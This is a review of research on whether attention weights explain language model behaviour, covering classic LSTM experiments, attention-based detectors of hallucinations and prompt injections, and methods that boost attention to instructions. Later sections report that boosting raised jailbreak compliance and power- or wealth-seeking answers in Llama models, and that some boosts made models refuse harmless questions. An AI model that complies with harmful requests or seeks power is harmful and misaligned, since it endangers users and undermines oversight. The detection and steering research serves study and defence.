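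When an encoder mixes information between words, attention weights can change a lot with little effect on the prediction. Suppose a review has three words, "waste", "was" and "movie", with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the encoder keeps the words separate, their scores might be −5, 0 and 0, which gives a probability of 0.018 that the review is positive. Exchanging the weights of "waste" and "was" raises it to 0.38. But an LSTM passes information along the sentence, so the scores might instead be −4.2, −4.0 and −3.8. The same exchange then raises the probability only from 0.016 to 0.018, because the vector at "was" already contains negative information from "waste", which reached it by a relay path through the LSTM.

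### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed the weights of chosen items in the final attention layer instead of rearranging them, which amounts to an attention knockout. In their main models, this layer weighted whole sentences, and texts averaged between four and sixteen sentences. The classifiers chose among five or ten classes, such as question topics or star ratings of reviews.

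Removing the most attended sentence changed the decision in only 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset, but this was still more often than removing a random sentence did. On questions from Yahoo Answers, removing the most attended sentence changed 8.7% of the decisions that the random removal left unchanged, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. Serrano and Smith suggest that redundancy partly explains why so few decisions changed, since several sentences of a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

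They therefore also removed items one after another until the decision changed. If a ranking puts the important items first, the change should come early. Ranking by attention beat a random order, but ranking by gradient usually did better. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did.

In recurrent models that weighed individual words, the decision often stayed the same until a large share of the words had been removed. It changed much sooner in models whose encoder combined each word with only the two neighbours on either side, and sooner still in models with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for separately transformed words. Together, the results make the encoder's mixing of information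 between words the best explanation for much of the failure.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing and directed their criticism at the swaps. They made two objections.

Jain and Wallace had treated the weights as free numbers, but a trained model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network. The adversarial search also ran separately for each text, and it never produced a single model that assigned such strange weights to all the texts and still classified them correctly. So the swapped weights were not an alternative explanation of how any actual model works. The search was also likely to succeed, because it could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one number.

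The other objection is that attention offers *an* explanation, and finding another doesn't refute it. A final layer can combine its inputs in many ways to reach the same result, but the trained model uses one of them. Jain and Wallace argued in the first version of their paper that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. In the published version, they drop that sentence, limit their conclusions to recurrent encoders and concede that the attention layer might be unlikely ever to produce the adversarial weights.

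The first objection is strong against the claim that the swapped weights explain the prediction equally well. It is weaker against the claim that the original weights made little difference to this prediction, because an intervention is supposed to cut a variable off from its usual causes. Swapping the weights may still push the network into states it has never encountered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern by requiring faithful attributions to predict the effects of interventions of a kind that the model met in training. Swapping the weights would not be an intervention of that kind.

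Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own. In the first, they fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the models. Performance, measured by the F1 score (1 is perfect), fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the news tasks. They set both news tasks aside because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its predictions.

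Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, to see how much attention varies from that alone. It hardly varied on short film-review sentences, but on texts about patients without diabetes it varied so much that the adversarial weights looked less remarkable.

The third test gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights are higher for informative words, they should help that network classify text.

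| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped more than those the simpler network learned for itself, so they are far from arbitrary.

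The adversary in the bottom row comes from the fourth test, which met their own demand for consistency. They trained a complete second model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending differently, by minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b).$$

The left-hand term is the difference between the predictions, the right-hand term rewards a difference between the attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training did produce such adversaries. On IMDb, the attention of one differed from the original by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69, while its predictions differed by only 0.014 and its F1 score was as good. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that this should concern anyone who wants one true account of a model from its attention. But because the trained adversaries had to be consistent across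 texts, they could not move their attention as far as the text-by-text search had for the same change in predictions, except on the review sentences, where attention hardly mattered.

The adversaries' weights were poor guides on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter count this in favour of ordinary attention, but that inference is only partly sound. The IMDb adversary whose weights produced the 0.700 in the table scored 0.905 itself, so it classified the reviews well. Its LSTM had probably moved the useful information to the positions it attended to, where a network that sees isolated words could not use it. The guide test shows whether weights mark informative words, but it doesn't show whether the model's decision depended on them.

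### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement was about what "explanation" means. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a second program trained on human-written explanations could produce convincing reasons for a classifier's decisions without any access to how the classifier made them.

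Wiegreffe and Pinter had already applied the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations to this dispute. The existence of very different weights that give the same prediction is a real problem if an explanation has to be faithful, but not if it only has to be plausible. The right test of plausibility is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

For prompts, only faithfulness matters. A heat map that highlights "Answer only in French" above a French response would look just as right if the model were continuing in French because its previous sentence was French. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from Jacovi and Goldberg, so a heat map can be unreliable for one word but fairly reliable for a paragraph.

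### From one attention layer to many

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes the direct use of attention weights for explanation as still under debate. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude that attention scores help us understand a language model but may not identify the explanation. In classification, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's position and supports it with a test that deletes the most attended sentences of a legal case to see whether the predictions change.

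Some reviews apply the 2019 results to models that the experiments did not cover. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) presents the replacement of attention weights as a critique of attention in transformers, although the models used were not transformers. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) credits Serrano and Smith with measurements on the heads of BERT. Serrano and Smith tested no such model and warned that multi-headed attention might behave differently. A transformer with 70 billion parameters has thousands of heads in dozens of layers (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026). Each part of the argument therefore needs to be checked separately for transformers.

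Replacing the attention weights in these classifiers does not test whether information from a prompt reaches the response through attention. In the LSTM classifiers, the recurrent network had already carried information between words before the attention layer, so equal weights hurt performance very little. A standard transformer has no other way to move information between tokens, even when its attention weights look uninformative.

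Different sets of attention weights can still produce the same output, and this can be shown exactly for a single head. Each value vector in Mistral-7B has 128 numbers. With 700 tokens in view, keeping a head's output unchanged imposes 128 equations on its weights, plus one for their sum, which leaves at least 571 independent directions in which the weights can change. In short texts there may be none. Because no weight can fall below zero, the possible changes can be small, but in a long context other weights would still produce the same output.

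In a bidirectional LSTM, the vector at any word may carry information from anywhere in the text. Language models with a causal mask also mix information between positions, but the tokens of a system prompt at the start of the context can draw only on each other. Whatever a head takes from those positions therefore comes from the system prompt, not the user's question. Within the system prompt, the vector at the full stop may still carry the content of "French", so the weights on single words remain unreliable. Adding up the attention weights on the whole system prompt solves that problem, but it still misses information from the system prompt that reaches the response through the tokens of the user's question.

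Evidence also suggests that the type of task matters. In a classifier that reads one text, attention acts only as a gate on each word, according to *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019). When the task involves a second text or generation, the weights also depend on that text or on the model's current state, as they do in a chatbot. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that, in tasks with two texts, attention agreed with other measures of importance and with human judgement. Jain and Wallace found weaker agreement in their own two-text tasks, with τ at about 0.3 for inference between sentences and 0.24 for questions about news articles. Attention can also be changed without changing the output when a model generates text. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a translation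 model produced the same word after the experimenters took all the attention off one source word and gave most of it to another.

The control results carry over least well to language models that generate text. Jain and Wallace held the word vectors fixed, and only a single output step followed the attention layer. In a transformer, changing the attention weights in layer 5 changes the queries, keys and values of every later layer. A generating model also takes its own output as input. Suppose a swap gave each of 200 response tokens a 1% chance of changing. The chance that at least one would change is 87%, and every token after it would have a different context. Many such changes would be harmless, such as "large" instead of "big", which is why Serrano and Smith thought that checking whether a decision changed was too coarse a measure for language modelling.

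Insensitivity to replaced attention weights therefore has to be shown again in models that generate text. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found some insensitivity when they raised attention to function words. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) provides observational evidence. It measured attention to instructions not to use a particular word, at the point where the model either used the word or avoided it. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention mass of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, while "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a few decisive heads.

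## Attention readings used to predict a model's errors

In several other tasks, unlike in the forbidden-word test, attention differs between a model's right and wrong answers, and researchers have used this difference to build error detectors. These detectors work as long as attention correlates with errors, whether or not it causes them.

### Questions about a false belief

Suppose a user writes, "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief, but many models answer no. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) asked ten open-weight models 1,000 questions of this kind. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters. Half the questions contained a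 false claim, and the models did 28 points worse on those on average. The gap grew to 50 points with the phrasing "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt".

For the false claims, Nguyen and Salim recorded attention from the last prompt token, a line break that the chat format adds after the user's message. The model produces the first token of its answer from that position. They added up the attention weights on the claim, which occurs twice in the question, and averaged the sum over all heads and layers.

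In all ten models, this attention mass was higher on average for questions the model got wrong. The difference was statistically significant in all of them except Llama 3.2 3B. Some of the comparisons include few errors. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave only 23 wrong answers.

A long claim collects more attention than a short one, and it may also be harder. Nguyen and Salim therefore fitted a regression for each model:

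$$m_q = \beta_0 + \beta_1 w_q + \beta_2 n_q .$$

Here $m_q$ is the attention mass on the claim in question $q$, $w_q$ is 1 if the model answered wrongly and 0 otherwise, and $n_q$ is the number of tokens in the claim. $\beta_1$ is then the difference in attention mass between wrong and right answers for claims of equal length. It was positive in all ten models and significant in the same nine. In Qwen 3.5 27B it was 0.015, compared with a raw difference of 0.022, so length explained about 30% of the raw difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, length explained almost none of it.

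A tendency to check facts could make a model both attend more to the claim and answer no, and the regression cannot rule out this common cause. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and in about 43% of the sampled cases this reasoning checked whether the claim was true. In those cases, the models answered 25% of the false-claim questions correctly, compared with 76% in the rest. Prompts that forbade fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for "believe" and three similar expressions. If fact-checking is the common cause, the extra attention might help cause the error or might only be a side effect.

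Nguyen and Salim tested this by adding a negative number to the score from each answer token to each claim token, in every head and layer. For Llama 3.1 8B they used −2, which multiplies a claim token's exponential by about 0.14 before the softmax rescales the weights. They chose the value for each model on a small set of questions and tested it on others.

| Model | Attention mass, right answers | Attention mass, wrong answers | Accuracy before → after suppression (%) |
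|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.038 | 0.071 | 64.7 → 64.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.015 | 0.024 | 97.4 → 98.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.035 | 0.057 | 88.1 → 89.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.013 | 0.021 | 94.9 → 95.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.011 | 0.016 | 97.4 → 98.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.022 | 73.9 → 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.013 | 0.018 | 87.6 → 88.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.054 | 0.071 | 63.2 → 64.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.085 | 0.098 | 57.7 → 57.8 |
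| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.015 | 0.015 | 40.1 → 37.7 |

The attention columns cover only false claims, while the accuracy column averages over true and false ones. Suppression clearly improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, but no other model gained more than a point. When Llama was asked instead whether the claims were true, its accuracy fell by only a point, so suppression had not simply made it answer yes more often. Some of the other models had little room to improve, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had plenty, and it also had the largest difference in attention. The size of that difference did not predict whether suppression would help.

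The failures don't show that attention to the claim is harmless in the other models. The suppression applied only to tokens after the prompt, so the last prompt token, where Nguyen and Salim had taken their reading, still attended to the claim and could pass information about it to later tokens. A stronger test would suppress attention from that token too, and compare the effect with that of suppressing attention to the same number of other words in the prompt. To separate the effects of attention and fact-checking, an experimenter could forbid fact-checking but hold attention to the claim at its earlier level. If accuracy still rose, the error would not depend on the extra attention.

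*Attention Satisfies* (2023) found the opposite pattern in over 40,000 factual prompts. The model paid less attention to the words that constrain the answer when it got the fact wrong. This difference makes sense because those words determine the right answer to a factual question, whereas the truth of the claim is irrelevant to a question about belief.

### Statements that the source does not support

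A model that summarises an article sometimes adds details that are not in it. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to detect these additions, a kind of hallucination, by comparing attention to the supplied text with attention to the response so far. For each head at response position $t$, they computed the lookback ratio

$$\mathrm{LR}_t = \frac{\bar a_t(\text{context})}{\bar a_t(\text{context}) + \bar a_t(\text{new})},$$

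where each $\bar a_t$ is the average attention weight per token. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads and so yields 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged these over a stretch of the response and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the stretch was supported.

They used 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about supplied documents, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts. They scored the detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.912 when trained and tested on question answering, and 0.853 when they then applied it to summaries. A classifier that read the model's hidden states did about as well (0.914 and 0.836). For these scores, someone had already marked where each stretch of text begins and ends. With fixed windows of eight tokens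 instead, the detector's score on summaries fell to 0.661.

In some heads, a high lookback ratio predicted a supported statement, while in others, high attention to the response itself did. Chuang and colleagues suggest that attention to the response may keep it consistent with itself. A detector that used both groups of heads did better than detectors that used only one.

The detector also worked on the larger LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, but only after a fitted regression translated its 1,600 heads into the smaller model's 1,024. It then scored 0.735 on summaries, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained directly on the larger model. Transfer between model families is much harder. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios at matching positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and found a correlation of 0.04. The detector averaged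 0.515 when trained on five models and tested on a sixth, and aligning the heads first raised this only to 0.571.

LEMON, the paper's own detector, gives the same result however the attention heads within a layer are numbered. It uses the probabilities of the generated tokens as well as attention, and it averaged 0.694 on unseen models. It scored 0.656 without the probabilities and 0.645 without attention, so adding attention to the probabilities raised the score by only 0.049.

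Chuang and colleagues also used their detector to improve the output. At each step, the model generated eight possible continuations and the detector picked one, which raised the share of correct summaries on another news dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%. This improvement does not show whether the attention patterns cause the errors, because the researchers never altered the model's attention. The detector could pick good continuations just as well if the patterns were only a symptom of the errors.

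### Length and position as hidden causes

The lookback ratio can change even when a head's division of attention stays the same. Suppose a head always gives 0.6 of its attention to a 1,000-token article and 0.4 to the response so far. Its lookback ratio is about 0.01 after 10 response tokens and 0.13 after 100, because the same 0.4 is spread over ten times as many tokens. If unsupported statements tend to come at a particular point in a response, a detector that uses the ratio could find them partly because the ratio varies with position.

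*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines image captions that mention objects not in the picture. These mentions tend to come late in a caption. Predicting them only from the object's token position in the caption gave an average AUROC of 0.797 across six models. The best detector that used internal signals reached 0.813.

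They then chose objects mentioned late in a caption and either deleted the sentences before them or replaced those sentences with text unrelated to the image. Both changes remove information, but only deletion moves the object much closer to the start of the caption. By comparing the two, they attributed about 93% of the fall in one attention-based detector's scores, and about 98% in another's, to position alone.

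An object's position in the caption can reverse the apparent relationship between attention and error. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found that a captioning model attended to the image more, on average, when it named a real object than when it invented one. But attention to the image declines as a caption goes on, and invented objects come later. At most positions, the model attended to the image at least as much for invented objects as for real ones.

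*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that, in text models, the length of a response alone often detects hallucinations as well as more elaborate methods do. But position does not explain everything. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) removed the normal trend with position from the attention of individual heads, and the heads still departed from normal almost as consistently during hallucinations.

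Intervening at a fixed point in a response avoids the problem. An experimenter could stop a model just before it writes an unsupported statement, raise attention to the article in the heads that the detector relies on, and see whether the model writes something else. Making the same change in an equal number of random heads would show whether the detector's heads matter in particular. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) used this control in five image-and-text models, though it switched heads off instead of redirecting their attention. Switching off random heads hardly changed the hallucination rate, unlike switching off the selected ones.

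*COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) partly carries out such a test for text. Its system raises attention to the supplied text whenever a detector similar to Lookback Lens predicts a hallucination. Hallucination rates were 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points lower than in the unmodified models. This supports a causal role for attention, but the system also reduces attention to the question and the response so far, and either reduction could contribute to the effect.

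### Instructions hidden in the data

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model is supposed to process, such as a line in an email telling an assistant to do something its user never asked for. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) noticed that when the material contained an injection, some attention heads at the last prompt token attended less to the original instruction. Their detector averages the attention mass on that instruction over the heads with the clearest drop, and flags the input if the average is low.

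To find those heads, they took 30 sentences written by GPT-4, made a copy of each with a simple injection, and kept every head for which

$$\mu_N - k\sigma_N > \mu_A + k\sigma_A .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention mass on the instruction, for normal ($N$) and attacked ($A$) sentences. With $k = 4$, only three of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B (about 0.3%) qualified. On five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the detector had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on a dataset from the company deepset. The method carries over between models, but the heads have to be chosen again for each one.

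A head chosen for its score on a few examples may have scored well by luck. If 1,024 heads varied independently and carried no information about injections, the best of them would still reach an AUROC of about 0.77 on 25 attacked and 25 normal examples. Hung and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing heads on synthetic sentences, but they compared values of $k$ on the deepset data that they also used for scoring. The AUROC for Llama 3 was 0.986 at $k = 4$, 0.869 at $k = 5$ and 0.821 with all heads. Picking $k$ from such a comparison would tune the detector to the test data, although the benefit would have been small because $k = 3$ gave 0.985.

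The detector had more trouble with new kinds of data. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested it on the same five models and confirmed its average of 0.97 on deepset. It averaged 0.57 on AgentDojo, where the injections are inside long outputs from an AI agent's tools. Choosing the heads on AgentDojo raised this only to 0.62. In Qwen2 1.5B, about 42% of heads attended *more* to the original instruction relative to the data when there was an injection, and the selection rule discards all such heads.

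Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, weights every head by how well that head separates the two classes, and can use differences in either direction. It reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo but at most 0.65 after training on the other benchmarks. They had only 51 AgentDojo examples, so the exact figures are uncertain. *AlignSentinel* (2026) also trains a classifier on all the heads, arguing that averaging a few of them discards most of the information.

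Attention seems to be more informative about whether a model obeys an injection than about whether one is present. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested how well Attention Tracker distinguished attacks from harmless inputs on two recent models. For successful attacks, the AUROC was 0.949 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.887 on Gemma-4-26B. For failed attacks, it was only 0.691 and 0.636. A classifier trained on hidden states to recognise injections was better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones.

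One would expect this if attention carried the injected instruction into the response. But the successful attacks may also have differed in wording, length or source, as Gupta and Tembey acknowledge. In particular, 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma were failed attacks that Gupta and Tembey had strengthened using a common recipe. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the same attention readings to train one classifier to detect an injection and another to predict whether it will succeed. Gupta and Tembey report that the presence score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the success classifier. Even the higher score does not show that attention causes attacks to succeed.

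A causal test would block attention to the injected instruction from the last prompt token, the response tokens and any other later tokens that could relay it, and compare this with blocking an equally long piece of ordinary data. If the model returned to its original task only when the injection was blocked, attention to the injection would be a cause of the failure. Blocking the injection also increases the original instruction's share of attention, so a second test would restore attention to the original instruction by taking it from ordinary data, leaving attention to the injection unchanged. If the model then returned to its task, lost attention to the original instruction would also be a cause.

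## Raising attention to chosen tokens

Anyone who can run an open-weight model can change its attention weights while it runs. Several research groups have raised the attention to an instruction or a fact in the prompt, and in most of their tests the model then followed the instruction or used the fact more often. Raising attention to punctuation and short grammatical words had little benefit.

### The arithmetic of a boost

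The simplest boost multiplies the weights of the chosen tokens by a factor $M$ in each head, then divides every weight by the new total so that the weights sum to 1 again. If the chosen tokens had an attention mass of $\pi$, their new mass is

$$\pi' = \frac{M\pi}{1-\pi+M\pi}.$$

Suppose an instruction has a mass of 0.05 and $M$ is 10. The multiplication raises its mass to 0.5 and leaves the other tokens at 0.95, for a total of 1.45. Dividing by this total gives the instruction 0.5/1.45, or about 0.345, and the other tokens 0.655. The instruction's weights have risen only 6.9-fold, and every other token has lost 31% of its weight.

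The alternative is to add a constant $B$ to the chosen tokens' attention scores (logits) before the softmax. Since $e^{z+B} = e^B e^z$, this multiplies their exponentials by $e^B$, and the softmax then normalizes the weights to sum to 1. Adding $\ln 10$, about 2.3, gives the same weights as multiplying the chosen tokens' weights by 10 after the softmax and renormalizing.

Both versions preserve the proportions among the chosen tokens. If "French" had four times the weight of "only" before the boost, it still does afterwards. Adding a constant to the weights themselves would change the proportions. For example, adding 0.5 would turn weights of 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.54 and 0.51, which are almost equal.

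Because the proportions stay the same, a boost in one head does not change $\bar u_P$, the average transformed value of the chosen tokens, or $\bar u_R$, the average for the rest. It only changes how the head mixes them:

$$o_t' - o_t = (\pi'-\pi)\,(\bar u_P - \bar u_R).$$

The experimenter controls the first factor, but the second depends on the tokens' value vectors. If the two averages are equal, boosting attention to the chosen tokens cannot change that head's output. The formula, like the decomposition it comes from, holds only within one layer.

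### PASTA and the choice of heads

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which raises attention to chosen text in selected heads only. In those heads, it multiplies the weights of all other tokens by 0.01 and renormalises, which is the same as multiplying the chosen weights by 100 before renormalising. If the chosen text had 0.05 of a head's attention, it now gets 0.84.

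To find those heads, Zhang and colleagues boosted each head on its own and measured the model's performance on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks. They kept the heads that ranked near the top for every task. In LLaMA-7B, which has 1,024 heads, 53 were in the top 400 for all four tasks. About 24 would have been if the four rankings were unrelated. Boosting some heads therefore does seem to help in general, but the selection probably also includes heads that ranked high by chance.

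The models were LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Two of the four tasks tested whether the models followed instructions. One instruction was to give a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, and the other was to rewrite a biography with "they" in place of "he" or "she". In the third task, the model had to name a person's occupation from a biography, and attention was boosted to the opening sentence, which states the occupation. In the fourth, CounterFact, the prompt contained an old fact and a new one that contradicted it, for example that a basketball player now plays baseball. Attention was boosted to the new fact, and the model succeeded if it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

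PASTA raised the average score from 67.3% to 95.5% on LLaMA-7B and from 45.0% to 85.2% on GPT-J. When Zhang and colleagues chose the heads without using the task under test, the averages were 85.9% and 77.8%. These were still well above the 73.5% and 59.7% they got by putting three worked examples in the prompt. Emphasizing the chosen text with asterisks lowered both models' scores.

Without the attention boost, rephrasing the instructions also raised the average across the two instruction tasks and both models, from 47.9% to 67.1%. With PASTA, the average was 83.5% for the original wording and 86.9% for the new wording, so the boost also made the models less sensitive to phrasing.

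On the JSON task, the boost made GPT-J produce the required format more often but use the biography less well. The share of its outputs that were valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, while the share with the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. Boosting more heads made LLaMA-7B follow the instructions more closely up to a point, beyond which its answers got worse. Boosting all of its heads made its JSON worse than no boost did. This is unsurprising at PASTA's strength, because even a head with 0.01 of its attention on the instruction would end up with 0.5 of it there.

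The CounterFact results rose to over 98% on both models, but they are weaker evidence about instructions, because the boost itself indicates which of two competing facts the experimenter wants. A head that copies the words it attends to would produce the new answer even if the model did not distinguish "previously" from "currently". A useful control would be to boost the old fact and see whether the model switched back.

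### Spotlight and a target share of attention

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, avoid the search for heads by setting a target share of attention $\tau$, 0.1 in their main experiments. At each position, in every head and layer, their method Spotlight compares the current mass on the chosen text with the target. If the mass is already high enough, Spotlight does nothing. Otherwise it adds $\ln(\tau/\pi)$ to the chosen tokens' scores, which makes $M$ equal to $\tau/\pi$ and gives

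$$\pi' = \frac{\tau}{1-\pi+\tau}.$$

The result falls short of the target. For $\tau = 0.1$ it is at least 0.091, and for $\tau = 0.4$ it can be as low as 0.286. A factor of $\tau(1-\pi)/(\pi(1-\tau))$ would hit the target exactly.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Granite 3.1 and Mistral families. They tested them on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. With Spotlight, the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points in all seven models, including from 42% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B. PASTA changed this share by −3 to +3 points.

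On HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from two of ten paragraphs, Spotlight raised exact-match scores by 2 to 6 points. But here Spotlight increased attention to the facts needed for the answer, and a user would not normally know in advance which facts those are.

Raising attention to an instruction too much can make a model refuse harmless questions or write incoherently. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models a system prompt that listed harmful topics and told them to reply "I cannot answer" to questions about them. With Spotlight, the models' use of that exact reply to harmful requests rose by 9.7% on average, and they still answered most harmless questions. With higher attention targets, they refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and an extreme target made the output of Qwen2.5 7B incoherent. PASTA made two models refuse every harmless question in the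 test.

Spotlight worked better when it boosted all heads than when it boosted a few. In Llama 3.1 8B, boosting a single layer, or a single head in one layer, often lowered performance on IFEval. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' results with PASTA, but the two methods differ greatly in strength. PASTA can raise the share of a head's attention on the instruction close to 1, while Spotlight at its usual target never raises it above 0.1.

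Venkateswaran and Contractor also report that changing the scores works better than changing the weights directly, especially at high targets. As shown above, scaling the chosen tokens' weights and renormalising is the same as adding a constant to their scores, so the choice between scores and weights can't by itself explain this result. The difference may arise because the changed weights no longer sum to 1, or because the two methods leave different amounts of attention on the chosen tokens.

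### InstABoost and competing rules

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, went back to a fixed factor but applied it in every head and layer. Their method, InstABoost, uses a factor of at most 20, which they tuned for each task. The methods treat heads very differently, depending on how much attention a head gives the instruction to begin with:

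| Mass before the boost | PASTA, selected head (×100) | InstABoost (×10) | Spotlight (target 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 0.840 | 0.345 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 0.962 | 0.714 | 0.2 |

InstABoost barely changes heads that give the instruction almost no attention, which is why Guardieiro and colleagues think it doesn't require choosing which heads to change. Spotlight raises the weights on the instruction most in those heads. If one of them normally copies names from the user's question, Spotlight moves some of that head's attention to the instruction.

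Guardieiro and colleagues explain boosting as a competition between rules, using the earlier Logicbreaks framework. Each rule has a condition and a consequence. For example, an instruction to sound sad adds a rule about tone, and a question about rivers adds rules about content. The framework assumes that attention is divided equally among the rules whose conditions hold and that almost none goes to the rest. If $r$ instruction rules and $k$ context rules apply, boosting the instruction rules by a factor of $M$ gives each of them a weight of $M/(rM+k)$ and each context rule a weight of $1/(rM+k)$.

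They then prove that boosting makes it harder for context to override the instruction. To erase a fact that holds, or insert one that does not follow from the instruction, the context must push harder by a factor of

$$\frac{rM+k}{r+k}.$$

With one instruction rule, 19 context rules and $M = 10$, this comes to 29/20, or 1.45, the same as in the example at the start, because one rule in 20 has a mass of 0.05. The theorem is essentially the renormalisation formula applied to rules, and the gain it guarantees is much less than tenfold unless instruction rules make up a large share of those that apply. In the framework, every generated step also adds to $k$, so a fixed boost gives less protection as the response grows. Boosts that grow with the length of the text and a method called split-softmax are meant to address this.

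The same formula implies a drawback, which is that context rules the answer needs also lose weight, and they stop having any effect if $M$ is too large. Guardieiro and colleagues checked the predictions on a small model trained for a synthetic logic task. With larger boosts, a disruptive text had to be repeated more times before the model dropped a fact or suppressed a rule, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. The test supports the theory for that kind of model, but it does not show that a chatbot handles instructions as a set of competing rules.

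They tested InstABoost itself on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The instructions asked the model to express an emotion, answer as if it sought power or wealth, comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), answer questions correctly, or continue a toxic sentence politely. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | Instruction alone | PASTA | Spotlight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
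| Power or wealth | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Jailbreak | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |
| Question answering | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| Polite continuation | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

Boosting clearly helped with tone and persona, but not at all with factual questions. An instruction to give the correct answer contains no information about that answer, so extra attention to it adds nothing useful. The comparison somewhat favours InstABoost, because PASTA ran at a fixed strength with a fixed set of heads. The pattern also varied between models. On gemma-7b-it, InstABoost raised wealth-seeking in free-form answers from 0.38 to 0.84, but power-seeking was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for the instruction alone.

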